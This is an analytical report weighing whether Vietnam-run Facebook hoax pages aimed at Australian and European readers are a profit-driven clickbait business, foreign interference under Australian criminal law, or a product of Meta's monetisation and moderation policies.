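A business without a political aim would treat each country as a market and publish whatever its readers click on. Reports from outside Australia largely fit this description. Lead Stories recounts that the fact-checkers of Källkritikbyrån linked AI-generated hoaxes in Sweden to BeeUp in the summer of 2025. A year later, a "fake news farm" in Vietnam used the disappearance of an 18-year-old to attract millions of views, according to an investigation by the Swedish newspaper Skaraborgs Nyheter, retold in *Báo Thụy Điển phanh phui điều tra chấn động* (Vũ Anh, 2026). The false condolences for Australian swimmers similarly used personal misfortune to attract readers.

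The Swedish case also produced a better trace than a tool or a contact page. Phương Linh (2026), in *Bí ẩn 'Hupchao'*, reports that the nickname Hupchao led to a Hanoi company with 1,700 fan pages and 10 million followers. Vermanen and colleagues report that Hupchao is Hung's nickname. An unusual nickname normally belongs to one person, whereas a tool such as FbTarget has many customers. Nobody has published as good a trace for an Australian page.

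If BeeUp had 1,700 pages and 25 employees, each employee looked after an average of 68 pages. If earning a Hanoi salary takes about 1.7 million views a month, as estimated earlier, and each page has two posts a day, posts would need to average only about 400 views to cover the employee's pay. The company can make money even if most of the stories fail, which may be why nobody puts much effort into them. It also means an absurd story about Albanese can be worth posting without a political sponsor.

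These articles on the Swedish case appeared in Vietnam's state-supervised press. *Bí mật đằng sau những 'nông trại click' AI' tại Việt Nam* (Vũ Anh, 2026) appeared there too, and treats the AI click farms preying on the Nordic market as a warning about the dark side of artificial intelligence. A government that secretly used such companies would have good reason to keep them out of its newspapers. The coverage is only modest evidence for the business view, because one part of a government may not know what another is doing.

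Similar pages have appeared in many other countries, including New Zealand and Canada. In the spring of 2026, the Polish fact-checkers of Demagog found Vietnamese pages with false stories about politicians. At about the same time, Political Capital, a Hungarian research institute, found pages in Hungarian, French and Polish. In the United States, Lead Stories has written about such networks since 2021. It has found at least 300 pages, with stories about more than 500 public figures, from the rapper 50 Cent to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Duke says that people in Vietnam almost always manage the accounts behind this kind of spam.

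Advertising money explains why pages would mislead Swedes about a missing girl, Belgians about a cyclist and Australians about a swimmer, whereas it is hard to think of a government that would want to do all three. This range of countries is limited evidence, though, because fact-checkers mostly examine pages in their own language, so the list partly reflects where they work. Hung's remark about low-earning countries is better evidence that operators choose countries by income. A company could also run ordinary clickbait in several countries and work for a political client in another.

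A network with Vietnamese connections can also be political. In 2019, a network called The BL used fake profiles to promote American political content on Facebook. Snopes' *If Facebook Is Dealing with Deceptive ‘BL’ Network, It’s Not Working* (2019) identified it as a renamed English-language edition of Epoch Times Vietnam, with several links to the media companies of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government bans. After Snopes' first story on the subject, the registration of a server that The BL used changed from "Epoch Times Vietnam" to "The Beauty of Life". So people in Vietnam have helped to run a political network aimed at foreigners, though it belonged to a media group rather than the Vietnamese state. Unlike the Australian pages, The BL had a news organisation with a known cause behind it, and nobody has found such an organisation behind soapspoiler.net.

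The same kind of business exists outside Vietnam. The pages that the Center for the Study of Organized Hate linked to Cambodia posed as small newsrooms in Seattle, New York and Washington. They mixed death hoaxes and celebrity gossip with hostile posts about Muslims and immigrants. Their websites were new, and all 33 registration dates that the centre could retrieve fell between December 2025 and October 2026.

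The Cambodian case also shows how weak traces can together support a fairly strong conclusion. Facebook disclosed the administrators' countries for only 119 of the 500 pages, and 56 of those had at least one administrator in Cambodia. Outside Facebook's record, eight websites had public registration addresses, all in Siem Reap province. On 29 sites built with the publishing software WordPress, the people posting articles mostly used names typical of Khmer speakers. Any one of these traces could mislead, but making them all agree would take an elaborate deception. AAP's evidence on the three fake newspapers is similarly consistent, since the administrators' locations and both company names point to Vietnam. In both cases the evidence indicates only a location, so identifying the pages' owners would require further evidence.

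### Where the money goes

Administrators do the daily work, but the profit may go to someone in another country. A Dutch foundation, Justice for Prosperity, came closest to finding out who collects it. Its *Polarisatie als verdienmodel* ("Polarisation as a business model") covers 251 Dutch pages in 2026, 85% of which had at least one administrator abroad, most often in Vietnam. Some of the linked websites used .vn, the Vietnamese domain, and the addresses of individual articles contained Vietnamese-looking usernames such as "thanhtam" and "ngocanh".

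Yet a young couple in the Dutch city of Groningen ran one of the networks from their home. It had 21 pages with more than 620,000 followers and was almost entirely automated. The couple had registered the pages and seven websites through a holding company. In their reply to Justice for Prosperity, they called the sites digital media platforms for a broad audience and denied any intention to polarise or spread disinformation. They also asked the foundation not to identify them.

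The Groningen couple's case matters for Australia because it shows that people can find this trade worthwhile in their own country, and because Facebook's transparency data would not reveal an Australian who owned a website and paid workers in Hanoi to bring it readers. The couple are not themselves an example of a Western owner with Vietnamese staff, and neither AAP nor AFP has found an Australian one. Finding one would not make the business view less true.

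To look for owners, Justice for Prosperity grouped pages by the website they linked to. This placed 203 seemingly independent pages in 15 networks. In the largest, 30 pages with different names and designs all linked to primeanglenews.com. Another 18 pages linked to travel2days.com and 14 to vietwedding.net. Judging by their names, those two sites began with holidays and weddings. They now carry Dutch news, just as soapspoiler.net moved from the soap opera Emmerdale to Australian politics. The foundation thinks each network very probably has a single owner. That is reasonable, although a site's owner could also pay several independent page managers for sending it readers. The advertising companies' payment records would settle the question.

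### Why the stories lean to the right

In the Netherlands, the pages favour the right, although one might expect operators who care only about money to flatter both sides equally. In the headline of its own article on the joint investigation, Nieuwscheckers calls the pages' political output far-right propaganda. Justice for Prosperity recorded which side each post supported or attacked. About 88% of the posts with a clear political slant favoured the right, and on crime, posts favouring the right outnumbered those favouring the left by about twenty to one. Every network leaned right, as did all but one of the pages with enough political posts to judge.

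For example, a post from May 2026 claimed that asylum seekers were harassing women out running in the Dutch city of Arnhem. Nearly 80% of its more than 1,500 emoji reactions were angry. The source was two short TikTok videos of a dark-skinned boy walking along a street. They didn't show who the boy was or where he came from, and Justice for Prosperity matched the landmarks to Cologne, Germany.

The foundation's explanation is that this material makes money. Right-leaning posts made up a quarter of all posts but drew more than half of the angry reactions. Under right-leaning posts, 78% of the comments agreed with the post, compared with 15% under the few left-leaning ones. An operator with no political opinions who watched these numbers would soon post more right-leaning material.

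If right-leaning posts were 88% of those with a clear slant and a quarter of the total, then more than 70% of all posts had no clear slant. Dutch show business was the most common subject, and 170 of the 251 pages combined it with posts about asylum, politics or crime. A political campaign could use gossip as cover, but most of its effort would then go into posts with no clear slant.

The most detailed evidence comes from the Groningen network, because the foundation collected the whole history of one of its pages, 10,171 posts from October 2023 to February 2026. The page began with humour and lifestyle posts, and none were political in the first month. By October 2025, the month of a general election, more than half were political or polarising. The page published about 12 posts a day in the spring of 2025, more than 21 a day after a party left the government in August, and 26 on election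 day. Across the network, political posts received 3.4 times the usual interaction, and posts about Islam and religion received 4.3 times. The page republished high-scoring posts, and more than 2,300 of its posts were exact repeats.

A business that learned from its results would behave this way. The election timing also fits, since people click on politics more during elections, though a political campaign would be busiest then too. The repeats are stronger evidence for the business view, because an operator who reposts whatever scored well is choosing content by how readers respond. They do not exclude a political motive, since a campaigner also wants attention, and the couple in Groningen, unlike anyone posting from Hanoi, could vote in the election they were posting about.

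The foundation's explanation is also circular. A page that has posted against asylum seekers for months has collected followers who like such posts, and those followers will naturally reject a left-leaning one. The comments therefore show what pays on these pages, but not that left-wing pages with left-wing followers would earn less. The business view still needs an explanation for why all 15 Dutch networks made the same choice, and imitation is a plausible one. Operators copy one another's stories, so a successful formula spreads quickly between networks, and few operators have reason to try an untested one. In Canada, operators used the same template for politicians of opposing parties, which suggests that the choice is not the same everywhere.

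Justice for Prosperity concludes that neither ideology nor a foreign state is behind the Dutch pages, and that money seems to be the only motive. Its evidence supports the claim about money better than the claim that no ideology or state is involved. The foundation studied posts, comments, websites and registrations, all of which show a working business. It would have needed to see who paid the operators to rule out a hidden client, and a client whose message already matched the most profitable kind of post would leave little sign in the posts.

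AAP and AFP have not made a comparable count for Australia, but a tilt like the Dutch one is likely because the usual plot has Hanson accusing Albanese, Wong or Fatima Payman. The Dutch explanation would also fit Australia. Chen and colleagues point to the rise of One Nation and the quarrels within the opposition as material the pages can use, and a writer in Hanoi looking for an Australian with devoted supporters and bitter opponents would soon find Hanson. The errors in the stories also suggest that the pages have no political aim. Some stories place a politician in the wrong chamber, a mistake that people working for that politician would probably avoid.

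Stories made for money can still spread beyond the business that made them. Justice for Prosperity tracked posts about Dutch centres for asylum seekers from one foreign account, named La Thinh Thanh. Groups such as Defend United shared the posts with people who were already angry about the centres, and the posts then looked like a local protest. The foundation had seen Russian election material reach Dutch voters in a similarly indirect way, through Germany. A reader who sees such a post after it has been passed on cannot tell whether the original poster wanted money or wanted to change a country's politics.

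## The view that the pages are foreign interference

A One Nation spokesperson told AFP that the sports pages were "a clear case of foreign interference in domestic Australian politics". In the remark Chen and colleagues quote, the spokesperson blamed no particular government. The pages are foreign interference in the everyday sense, because foreigners are plainly using them to deceive Australian voters. Under Australian criminal law, somebody must also be acting for or with a foreign government or a similar body, and neither AFP nor AAP found evidence that anyone was.

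### Who makes the charge

One Nation's complaint is surprising because many foreign-run accounts flatter its leader, Pauline Hanson. *The Repost #10* (2026), from RMIT University in Melbourne, summarises an investigation in which the ABC's verification team analysed about 370 images that 14 such accounts posted in one week. More than half featured Hanson, typically as a crusader battling her opponents, while Anthony Albanese was portrayed less favourably. The party has a reason to distance itself from the accounts whether or not it knows anything about them, so its statement is weak evidence of who runs them. The ABC team thought most of the accounts were run to make money.

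Alex Fein, a critic of One Nation, also uses the term "foreign interference" against the party. In redbridgeintel's *Call It What It Is*, Fein argues that Australians would use the term if a hostile state ran this sort of operation to swing their vote, and that they should use it now. Fein also wants people to stop treating One Nation's rise as organic. The argument has some merit because a reader who believes a fake quote is equally deceived whoever wrote it. But the hostile state in Fein's argument is hypothetical, so the argument is not evidence that one is behind the pages.

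Jeannie Paterson, who helps run a research centre on AI ethics at the University of Melbourne, told AFP that disinformation often aims "to destabilise communities and create an era of distrust" rather than to help a party, and that Australia was an ideal place for this at the moment. If so, the pages could be political even though they also publish stories that don't help Hanson. Some of the material fits this argument, such as the false claim, examined by Elmas, that Hanson had linked the Bondi attack to the return of the "ISIS brides".

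Divisive stories also attract clicks, so a content farm would have posted about Bondi just as a destabiliser would. The two should differ in how readily they post stories that bring people together. Lee describes one from the New Zealand page Northern Ocean, in which the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, and the foreign minister, Winston Peters, who lead different parties, spontaneously sang the national anthem in an open square. Somebody who wanted New Zealanders to distrust their politicians would have little use for this story, except to gather followers for later. The same is true of the stories about the footballer's invented homeless shelter and Hanson's invented gift to farmers and veterans. Paterson was speaking about disinformation in general, and AFP does not quote Paterson on who runs these pages.

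Albanese's office did not respond to AFP's request for comment, and the AFP report quotes no minister, electoral official or security agency. An Australian parliamentary committee has discussed the wider danger in *The risk of foreign interference*, which cites research by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The institute counted 41 elections and seven referendums with reported online interference between January 2010 and October 2020. Russia was the most active state, followed by China, and the committee also names Iran and North Korea. Vietnam's absence from this list is only a slight reason to doubt the Vietnamese state's involvement, because the count is six years old and includes only detected cases.

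### The legal test

Under section 92.2 of the Criminal Code, as in force on 18 February 2026, intentional foreign interference carries up to 20 years in prison (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, *Criminal Code Act 1995*, 2026). A prosecutor would have to prove all four elements of the general form of the offence.

| Element of the offence | Public evidence about the pages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A person engages in conduct | People in Vietnam manage pages that publish posts for Australians | Met |
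| The person acts for or with a "foreign principal", or such a body directs, funds or supervises the conduct | AAP and AFP report no such body | Not shown |
| The person intends to influence a political process or the exercise of a democratic right, to support foreign intelligence activities, or to harm national security | The operators' behaviour mostly suggests that they want money | Not shown |
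| Some part of the conduct is covert or deceptive, or involves a threat of serious harm or a demand with menaces | The pages carry invented quotes, and some pose as Australian newspapers | Met |

Section 92.3 creates a second offence, with a maximum penalty of 15 years in prison, that requires only recklessness about whether the conduct will have one of those effects. Recklessness means knowingly taking a substantial risk without justification. A writer in Hanoi who invents a corruption scandal about an Australian minister might well meet that test without caring who governs Australia. A profit motive would therefore not be a complete defence if a foreign government were paying for the posts. The case for calling the pages foreign interference depends on whether a foreign principal is involved.

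Besides governments, that term covers foreign political parties, organisations that exist primarily to pursue political objectives, and companies in which a foreign government holds more than half of the shares or votes. Vietnam's ruling Communist Party would count, as would a state-owned company. The accused need not have had a particular foreign principal in mind, so a subcontractor who knew that some foreign government was behind the job could be guilty without knowing which one.

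However, private advertising businesses and private individuals with strong opinions are not foreign principals merely because they are foreign. The BL, the 2019 political network with links to Epoch Times Vietnam and Falun Gong media, would be a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether the organisation behind it existed primarily for political ends.

The offence also does not cover an Australian party or donor paying an office in Hanoi to invent stories, which many people would call foreign interference, unless the Australian client was itself working for a foreign principal. No evidence shows that anyone has done this, but the ownership of some pro-Hanson pages is unknown. In The Klaxon, the journalist Anthony Klan describes sham news pages with names such as "Breaking News: Australia" and "Australia News Zone", which have thousands of members each and carry no political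 disclosures. One Nation did not answer questions about whether it funded them. The pages may have no connection to Vietnam.

On paper, being overseas would not protect the operators, because section 16.2 treats an electronic communication sent from outside Australia to a point inside it as conduct that occurs partly in Australia. Police could arrest and charge a suspect, but the case could not go further without the Attorney-General's written consent.

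### Reasons to suspect the Vietnamese state

Vietnam has people who could run such pages. In 2017 its army announced that it had a cyber unit of more than 10,000 people, known as Force 47, to fight "wrong views" on the internet. Its members have mainly worked domestically, defending the Communist Party in Vietnamese-language Facebook groups and targeting its critics. The unit could be ordered to write about Australian politics, but its existence is not evidence that it was.

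A case from Myanmar is a closer precedent because it linked a Vietnamese military company to fake news pages for foreigners. In 2020, Facebook removed 13 accounts and 10 pages run by people in Myanmar and Vietnam. The pages posed as independent news hubs for telecom customers, and their managers also pretended to be dissatisfied customers of particular companies. Facebook found links to Viettel, a telecom company owned by Vietnam's defence ministry, to Mytel, its affiliate in Myanmar, and to a private Vietnamese public relations firm.

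That network had an obvious beneficiary, though, because its posts claimed that telecom providers in Myanmar were failing, cheating their customers or about to leave the country. The Australian stories do not help any Vietnamese company or policy in a comparable way. They do not promote Vietnam's territorial claims or exports, and the people they attack are not known as enemies of the Vietnamese government.

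If anything, the pages work against Vietnam's interests. Vietnam and Australia raised their relationship to a comprehensive strategic partnership in 2024. Hanson made her name in 1996 by warning that Australia was in danger of being "swamped by Asians". A Vietnamese official who paid for stories in which Hanson humiliates Penny Wong would be helping a politician with that record and encouraging readers to tell an Asian-born foreign minister to go home. Governments do sometimes act against their own interests, and one official might have a private reason, but a suspicion that relies on either possibility should be backed by evidence.

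The administrators' locations do not suggest a military unit either. Summers and Banfield found that some pages also had administrators in Sierra Leone, Bangladesh or Afghanistan. An army would have little reason to share its pages with strangers in those countries, but a business might buy accounts or hire cheap help wherever it found them.

A more plausible claim is that the Vietnamese government tolerates the trade. BeeUp has an office in Hanoi, and newspapers under state supervision have written about its business. Australia could reasonably complain to Vietnam about that. But tolerance alone would not make the pages foreign interference in the legal sense, because failing to stop a company is different from directing, funding or supervising it.

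### What state campaigns look like

A useful comparison is Spamouflage, a pro-China network that the research company Graphika first identified in 2019 and Meta has attributed to Chinese law enforcement. DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) reports that its Facebook accounts have also posted about the fentanyl problem in the United States, Taiwan's 2024 elections and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. These countries have little in common as advertising markets, but all of them matter to Beijing. The campaign against the Tibetan institutions in exile has gone on for years despite largely failing to win a following among Tibetans, whereas a content farm with so few readers would have moved on to another topic.

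The Vietnam-run pages cover subjects that have little to do with any one government's foreign policy, and they change subject when another looks more rewarding. A state could still copy their methods, but this behaviour makes the known pages more like a business than like Spamouflage.

Other cases show why hostile content is not enough to identify a state. *Philippines China clashes trigger money making disinformation* (2024), an AFP report, examined 25 Facebook pages with invented stories about the South China Sea. One post, shared more than 25,000 times, claimed that "thousands of American troops" were coming to help the Philippines, and illustrated this with British troops leaving Afghanistan in 2021. All 25 pages sent readers to the same bogus news site, where some articles appeared under a chatbot's statement that it was a language model and could not do the task. A military propaganda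 unit could have chosen the same subject and been just as careless, but AFP treated the operation as a way of making money.

Observers can also easily mistake two operations for one. DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign* (2026) describes fake profiles from two networks that commented on the same posts by Filipino activists, including the League of Filipino Students and the labour federation Kilusang Mayo Uno. The activists' pages belonged to real people and groups, and neither network ran or rented them. The domestic network, which was aligned with the Philippine state, accused the activists of links to communist insurgents. The foreign network, Spamouflage, attacked President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. and promoted his rival, Vice President Sara Duterte. DFRLab judged that the two networks worked independently.

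In Australia, too, the several sets of accounts that post about Hanson may have different owners, so evidence against one set is weak evidence against the others. The Vietnam-run pages publish stories about her, Indonesian users copy the stories for money, and the pages that Klan found promote her.

DFRLab's report also illustrates how much evidence it takes to link fake accounts to a state body. DFRLab compared likes, follows and reposts, and found several connections to one army unit, the 2nd Civil-Military Operations Battalion. For example, a page identifying itself as one of the battalion's companies followed two obscure pages in the operation, each with fewer than 200 followers. One profile that followed five of the pages listed the armed forces as its employer and showed someone in a uniform with a civil-military operations patch. DFRLab still had only moderate confidence that the unit,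 or people connected with it, were involved. It could not rule out that the people running the operation merely supported the unit, or that a private contractor had done the work. AAP and AFP have not reported even this kind of connection between the Australian pages and a Vietnamese ministry, army unit or party office.

### Pages for hire

People who suspect foreign interference can accept nearly all of this and still reasonably argue that a business with an audience can sell access to it. A political client could pay the operators for an occasional story while they kept earning advertising money from gossip, and Facebook's transparency data would look the same.

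States buy this sort of help. According to DFRLab's summary of reporting by Reuters and the Philippine news site Rappler, China paid a Filipino firm, InfinitUs Marketing Solutions, to spread pro-China messages in an operation that came to light in 2025. The firm heavily promoted Facebook posts from the Chinese embassy. DFRLab also noticed that two Spamouflage profiles had uploaded a company logo with a Telegram username. The username led to a channel that sells Facebook profiles and was probably one of Spamouflage's suppliers. The same seller could therefore supply both clickbait businesses and state campaigns.

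Supporters of domestic politicians use similar methods. Allauigan (2026), in *‘Babification, tribute art’*, describes a coordinated network of Facebook pages that used AI-generated images to soften the image of the Duterte family and humour to attack its rivals. In Indonesia, paid "buzzers" stir up opinion online. The Lowy Institute's *Foreign interference and Indonesia's buzzer networks* finds that new data from X reveals networks spreading false narratives, but that it is still hard to tell who is behind them.

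The price would be trivial for a government. On the illustrative figures used earlier, a million views of a Facebook post earn the operator about $300 in advertising, so a client could double that income by offering another $300. If the pages already published what the client wanted, it would not need to pay. It could copy their stories to its own accounts, as the Indonesian users do. The client's conduct could then be foreign interference without making the original operators guilty of it.

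Somebody could rent the pages for political purposes, which is a reason to keep watching them. But the same is true of every clickbait page, so it isn't evidence that anybody has already done so. Lavigne and colleagues judged the network they studied to be commercially motivated. They might have missed an occasional paid story, although a client who wanted a lasting political effect would probably need more than that.

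### Evidence that would settle the question

Payments for particular stories would be the clearest sign of a client. Investigators would need to find money that came from neither advertising nor Meta, then trace it to a foreign principal. Some payments from public bodies would not count, because Lavigne and colleagues found that public-sector organisations had unknowingly helped to fund the network through automated advertising. Buying advertisements on Facebook can also expose an operator. Ilahad, one of the Philippine pages, ran an advertisement against a student group, which Facebook took down because it lacked a political label. The correct label would have revealed who was behind the advertisement.

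Instructions to BeeUp's employees, such as to protect one politician or repeat a foreign ministry's argument, would be nearly as good evidence. An order to write more about Hanson would prove little by itself, since a manager might give it after looking at the click figures.

Timing can help distinguish foreign interference from pages run for advertising money when posts don't follow the news. So far the Australian pages have mostly reacted to events. Their political stories, for example, began after Hanson's suspension from the Senate. By contrast, on 31 October 2025 a group of Philippine accounts posted the same text, which accused China of spreading fake news, paying online trolls and bribing politicians. Most posted once and then went quiet, which people trying to build an audience for advertisements would not normally do.

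Content that loses money might also be evidence of a political client. For example, a page might repeat a message for months though few people clicked on it, or leave out the link that earns its income. Stories about Hanson are not evidence of this kind while they remain popular. It would be stronger evidence if the pages kept praising her after readers had lost interest, or rejected a profitable story because it embarrassed a particular government.

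Google and Meta could check much of this without knowing who the client was, because they have records of advertising income and how posts performed. Those records might reveal pages that kept publishing at a loss. They would not show a direct payment from the client to an operator's bank account in Hanoi. Australian investigators would probably need Vietnam's cooperation to see that, which the Vietnamese government could refuse if it were the client.

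## The view that Facebook's payments and enforcement are the cause

Some critics think the nationality of the people running the pages matters less than what Facebook pays for and allows. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that social media companies pay creators more for posts that get more views and engagement, and that the resulting harm is "entirely preventable". If so, closing one office in Hanoi would achieve little, because operators in other countries would replace it.

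Facebook could be responsible because it pays people to publish such material, or because it fails to stop people who earn their money elsewhere. Meta pays some accounts that spread falsehoods, but there is little evidence that it pays the pages run from Vietnam, so the criticism of weak enforcement fits these pages better.

### How Facebook content monetisation works

Meta launched Facebook content monetisation in 2024 by merging several older schemes, such as advertisements on short videos. *Why Meta is paying for controversial content* (Cinque, 2026) explains that creators can earn money from public videos, stories, photos and text posts. They can register their interest, but they need an invitation from Meta to join, and Meta publishes no criteria for inviting them. In March 2026 Meta said that it would give more weight to "qualified views" (views that it deems eligible), longer watch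 time and deeper engagement. Creators see an approximate rate per thousand qualified views, but Meta does not disclose how it weighs views, watch time and engagement, so outsiders cannot work out what a particular post earned.

The invitation-only programme grew from about 2.7 million accounts in January 2025 to 12 million a year later, according to a summary of Rest of World's *Creators are cashing in on a "Facebook renaissance"*. More than 8 million of those accounts were in English and 1.7 million were in Indonesian, the next most common language. The English total probably includes many accounts run by people outside English-speaking countries, since anyone who writes for Australians will write in English.

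Facebook paid creators nearly US$3 billion in 2025. EMARKETER's *Meta monetization checks keep flowing to pages that break its rules*, citing the ABC, puts the number of paid accounts at around 16.2 million. That is well above Rest of World's count, and neither source explains the difference. Using the higher number, the average account earned about $185 in the year, although a small minority probably took most of the money. About 32 average accounts would cover one Hanoi salary of $500 a month. A BeeUp employee manages about twice that many pages, so such a company would have good reason to enrol its pages if Meta let it.

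Cinque distinguishes three sets of rules that people often confuse when they complain that Facebook "allows" something. They affect a page very differently if its income comes from an outside website.

| Facebook's rules | What they decide | Effect on a page that earns from an outside website |
|---|---|---|
| Community standards | Whether a post may stay on Facebook | Removal cuts off the clicks |
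| Distribution and recommendation rules | How widely Facebook shows the post | Less reach means fewer clicks |
| Monetisation rules | Whether Meta pays the creator for it | None, unless Meta also pays the page |

Meta has separate rules for which posts it removes, recommends and pays for, so it may leave a post up but refuse to recommend it, or recommend it widely without paying for it. Cinque worries that these systems may not work consistently at Facebook's scale. Provocative posts often perform well, so paying for performance encourages them unless enforcement reliably discourages them. Cinque does not think Meta intends to fund extremism, and adds that not every angry post succeeds.

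### Accounts that Meta pays

In August 2026, the ABC's fact-checking team, ABC NEWS Verify, investigated Australian accounts in the programme. According to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), the accounts included "a white nationalist with Neo-Nazi links and a prominent anti-vaxxer", and some of the content broke Meta's policies. Hugo Lennon, one of the people enrolled, has earned money from the programme since September 2025, according to EMARKETER. Lennon's recent videos cover replacement theory, the conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants.

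There is good evidence that these accounts were enrolled in Meta's earning programmes. The Yeshiva World's *META MONEY* says that the ABC used a public archive of Meta's own list of enrolled accounts, kept by What to Fix, a non-profit that studies how platforms pay creators. What to Fix's *What it Means for an Account to be in (and Removed from) Meta's Partner-Publisher List* explains that Meta checks whether an account is eligible, takes legal information from its administrator and then conducts another review. A listed account is probably earning money, though it must still post eligible content and register a payout account to withdraw any. The list does not show how much anyone earned, and Meta did not answer the ABC's questions about individual pages.

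Similar findings have come from other countries. *Meta Has Paid Far Right Accounts for Their Posts Ahead of the Midterms* (Pisoni, 2026) reported that the programme included American accounts promoting white supremacy and neo-Nazi rhetoric. In the Philippines, the fact-checking organisation VERA Files found that Meta still listed at least five pages as earning money even though VERA Files had repeatedly flagged them for disinformation. Two of them, Pinoy Trend and Masang Pilipino, had been listed as earning since 2019.

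*Truth, a casualty in Meta's content monetization program* (Docot, 2026) also describes a Philippine page that resembles the Vietnam-run ones more closely. Within two weeks of its creation on 21 April 2026, PH News Now was posting videos of an AI-generated newsreader who promised parents nonexistent payments of up to 10,000 pesos for each schoolchild. Six clips, each uploaded twice, drew more than 1.5 million views. The page attracted viewers without an established following or a quarrel between politicians, by making an offer that parents wanted to believe shortly before the school year began.

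The ABC's August findings support only part of the case against Meta. They show that Meta's checks let in people whose views its policies seem to exclude, but an anti-vaccine campaigner may believe what they post and might publish it without pay. What Cinque calls "meme factories" in Indonesia, India and China are a stronger example of payment creating the content. Their workers post in places such as pro-One Nation groups without really knowing who Pauline Hanson is, and they probably wouldn't do so unless they were paid.

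These creators and the Vietnam-run pages both use Hanson as bait and may look the same to an Australian reader, but their money comes from different sources. The Indonesian creators exploit Meta's own payments, so they earn when people watch or respond on Facebook. The pages that AAP and AFP examined sent people to websites full of advertisements. If Meta stopped paying everyone who posts falsehoods, the Indonesian creators could lose their income, but a website such as soapspoiler.net would still collect advertising money.

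### Whether the Vietnam-run pages also earn from Meta

The best evidence that some foreign-run pages use both sources of income comes from the ABC's earlier investigation, in March 2026, of accounts posting fake images of Australian politicians. RMIT reports that most of the accounts seemed to seek money either through Meta's programme or, "most commonly", by linking to fake news websites with advertisements. At least one account was in Vietnam. It had created a Facebook group called "Team Pauline Hanson", which gained almost 50,000 members before it was deleted.

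RMIT does not say which accounts used which method, so every account in Meta's programme may have been outside Vietnam. The ABC examined 20 overseas pages and found that most had administrators in Vietnam, which makes it more likely that at least one Vietnam-run page was enrolled. But nobody has published the name of an enrolled Vietnam-run page aimed at Australians.

Anyone with the names of the pages could search What to Fix's archive for them. AAP and AFP do not report having done this, though the ABC's August investigation showed that the method works. A match would show that a page was enrolled but not who owns it, because Meta keeps private the legal information that applicants supply.

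The operators have reasons both to apply to Meta's payment programme and to avoid it. They have already written the posts, so any payment would be extra income at almost no cost. But applicants must identify themselves to Meta, which the operators may not want to do, since they list an American hotel as their contact address. Meta's rules also exclude clickbait from payment, though Meta may not always enforce them. Since March 2026, the programme has put more weight on watch time, which favours videos that keep people on Facebook over posts meant to make them leave.

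### The loosening of moderation in January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the company would "get rid of fact-checkers" and replace them with notes written by users, starting in the United States. Fortune (2025) reported that Australia's treasurer, Jim Chalmers, called the decision "very concerning" and said the government had invested in the ABC and AAP to give people reliable news.

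In April 2025, false claims in the United States stopped receiving corrective labels and Meta stopped reducing their reach, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. One American hoax page, America's Last Line of Defense, has since claimed that it is growing faster than ever and earning money from Meta's programme.

Ending fact-checks also weakened the rules on payment. Meta's policy bars a post from earning money if an outside fact-checker has rated it false. The United States no longer has such ratings, and the users' notes carry no penalties. The rule still exists there, but it is unclear what would trigger it.

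In August 2025, *Celebrity slop* (Silverman, 2025) identified more than 100 foreign-run pages spreading hoaxes about American celebrities. They belonged to a loose network, apparently based mainly in Vietnam, which had used hundreds of pages with tens of millions of followers since January. When the broadcaster CBS cancelled Stephen Colbert's late-night show, one page falsely claimed he was starting a new one with the presenter Rachel Maddow. That post drew over 200,000 reactions, comments and shares. *Briefing* (Silverman and Mantzarlis, 2025) reported that the network also used hacked accounts.

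Many of the posts were "static videos", which show a single silent picture but benefit from video's popularity on Facebook. One, about Vanessa Bryant, the widow of basketball player Kobe Bryant, had more than 36 million views in four days, and the page put a link to an article in the comments. At the illustrative click and advertising rates used earlier, those views would have been worth about $10,800, or almost two years' salary in Hanoi. The real sum could be far lower, because Facebook may count a view when somebody scrolls past. Silverman thought the aim was to send readers to affiliated websites with advertisements, so this network fits the Vietnamese pattern rather than the Indonesian one.

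According to the headline of Silverman's article, the pages "thrive" under the relaxed moderation. They did well after the change, but the published findings don't compare them with similar pages before it. The hoax pages in Europe also count against such a simple explanation, because ending fact-checks in the United States cannot have removed the labels from posts in Dutch. AFP still works with Facebook's fact-checking programme in Asia and the European Union, as Digital Journal's copy of its April report notes, yet Belgian and Dutch readers ended up with more than 750 hoax pages.

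Facebook's policies may have affected Australia indirectly. A network that makes money from American readers can afford to target readers in other countries, and some of the Australian stories, such as the one about Kevin Rudd, are reworked American hoaxes. This explanation is plausible, but it would be more convincing if someone had shown that the same operators moved from posting about American celebrities to posting about Australian politicians.

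### Meta's defence

Meta's written rules already forbid most of what its critics object to. Posts rated false cannot earn money, and accounts that repeatedly share them can lose the right to earn money or advertise. A creator can also lose the right to earn money because of a violation by a connected person, company or payout account. When the ABC asked about the Australian accounts, Meta said it disables the earnings of creators who break its policies and may remove them from the programme for repeated breaches.

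Meta also takes pages down. It removed 13 from AFP's sports network and acted against 81 of 95 hoax pages that Silverman found for the American news organisation ProPublica. Indicator reports that these pages were managed by fake accounts or posed as American while posting about politics and social issues. Meta can enforce rules against this kind of deception without judging whether a political claim is true.

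Meta defends this approach in evidence to a British parliamentary committee, saying that it focuses on "behaviour, not content" when it removes covert networks. The principle makes sense because few people would want a company in California to decide which accusations against an Australian prime minister are true, but the company can establish fairly objectively that a supposed Sydney newspaper has all its staff in Hanoi.

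Meta's defence also rests partly on the scale of its enforcement. Meta told the committee that it removed 1.4 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2024 and 687 million in the second quarter of 2025, and that its proactive detection rate was consistently above 99%. In the first half of 2026 it also disrupted six networks for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, its term for accounts that work together and mislead people about who they are. It removed about 1,450 Facebook accounts, 199 pages and 704 Instagram accounts in those actions. In Vietnam, Meta suspended more than 116,000 Facebook accounts in its action against scams, according to VnExpress' *Facebook removes 5.4 million scam, fraud posts in Vietnam*.

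These numbers offer only limited reassurance. A detection rate of this kind normally means the share of removed accounts that a company found before users reported them, so it leaves out fake accounts that nobody noticed. The Vietnamese figures cover scams rather than invented news. The six covert networks came from Iran, Russia, China and Pakistan and together had 199 pages, about a quarter as many as the Dutch-language network run from Vietnam. Meta may treat pages like the Vietnam-run ones as ordinary spam, which would keep them out of the count of covert networks.

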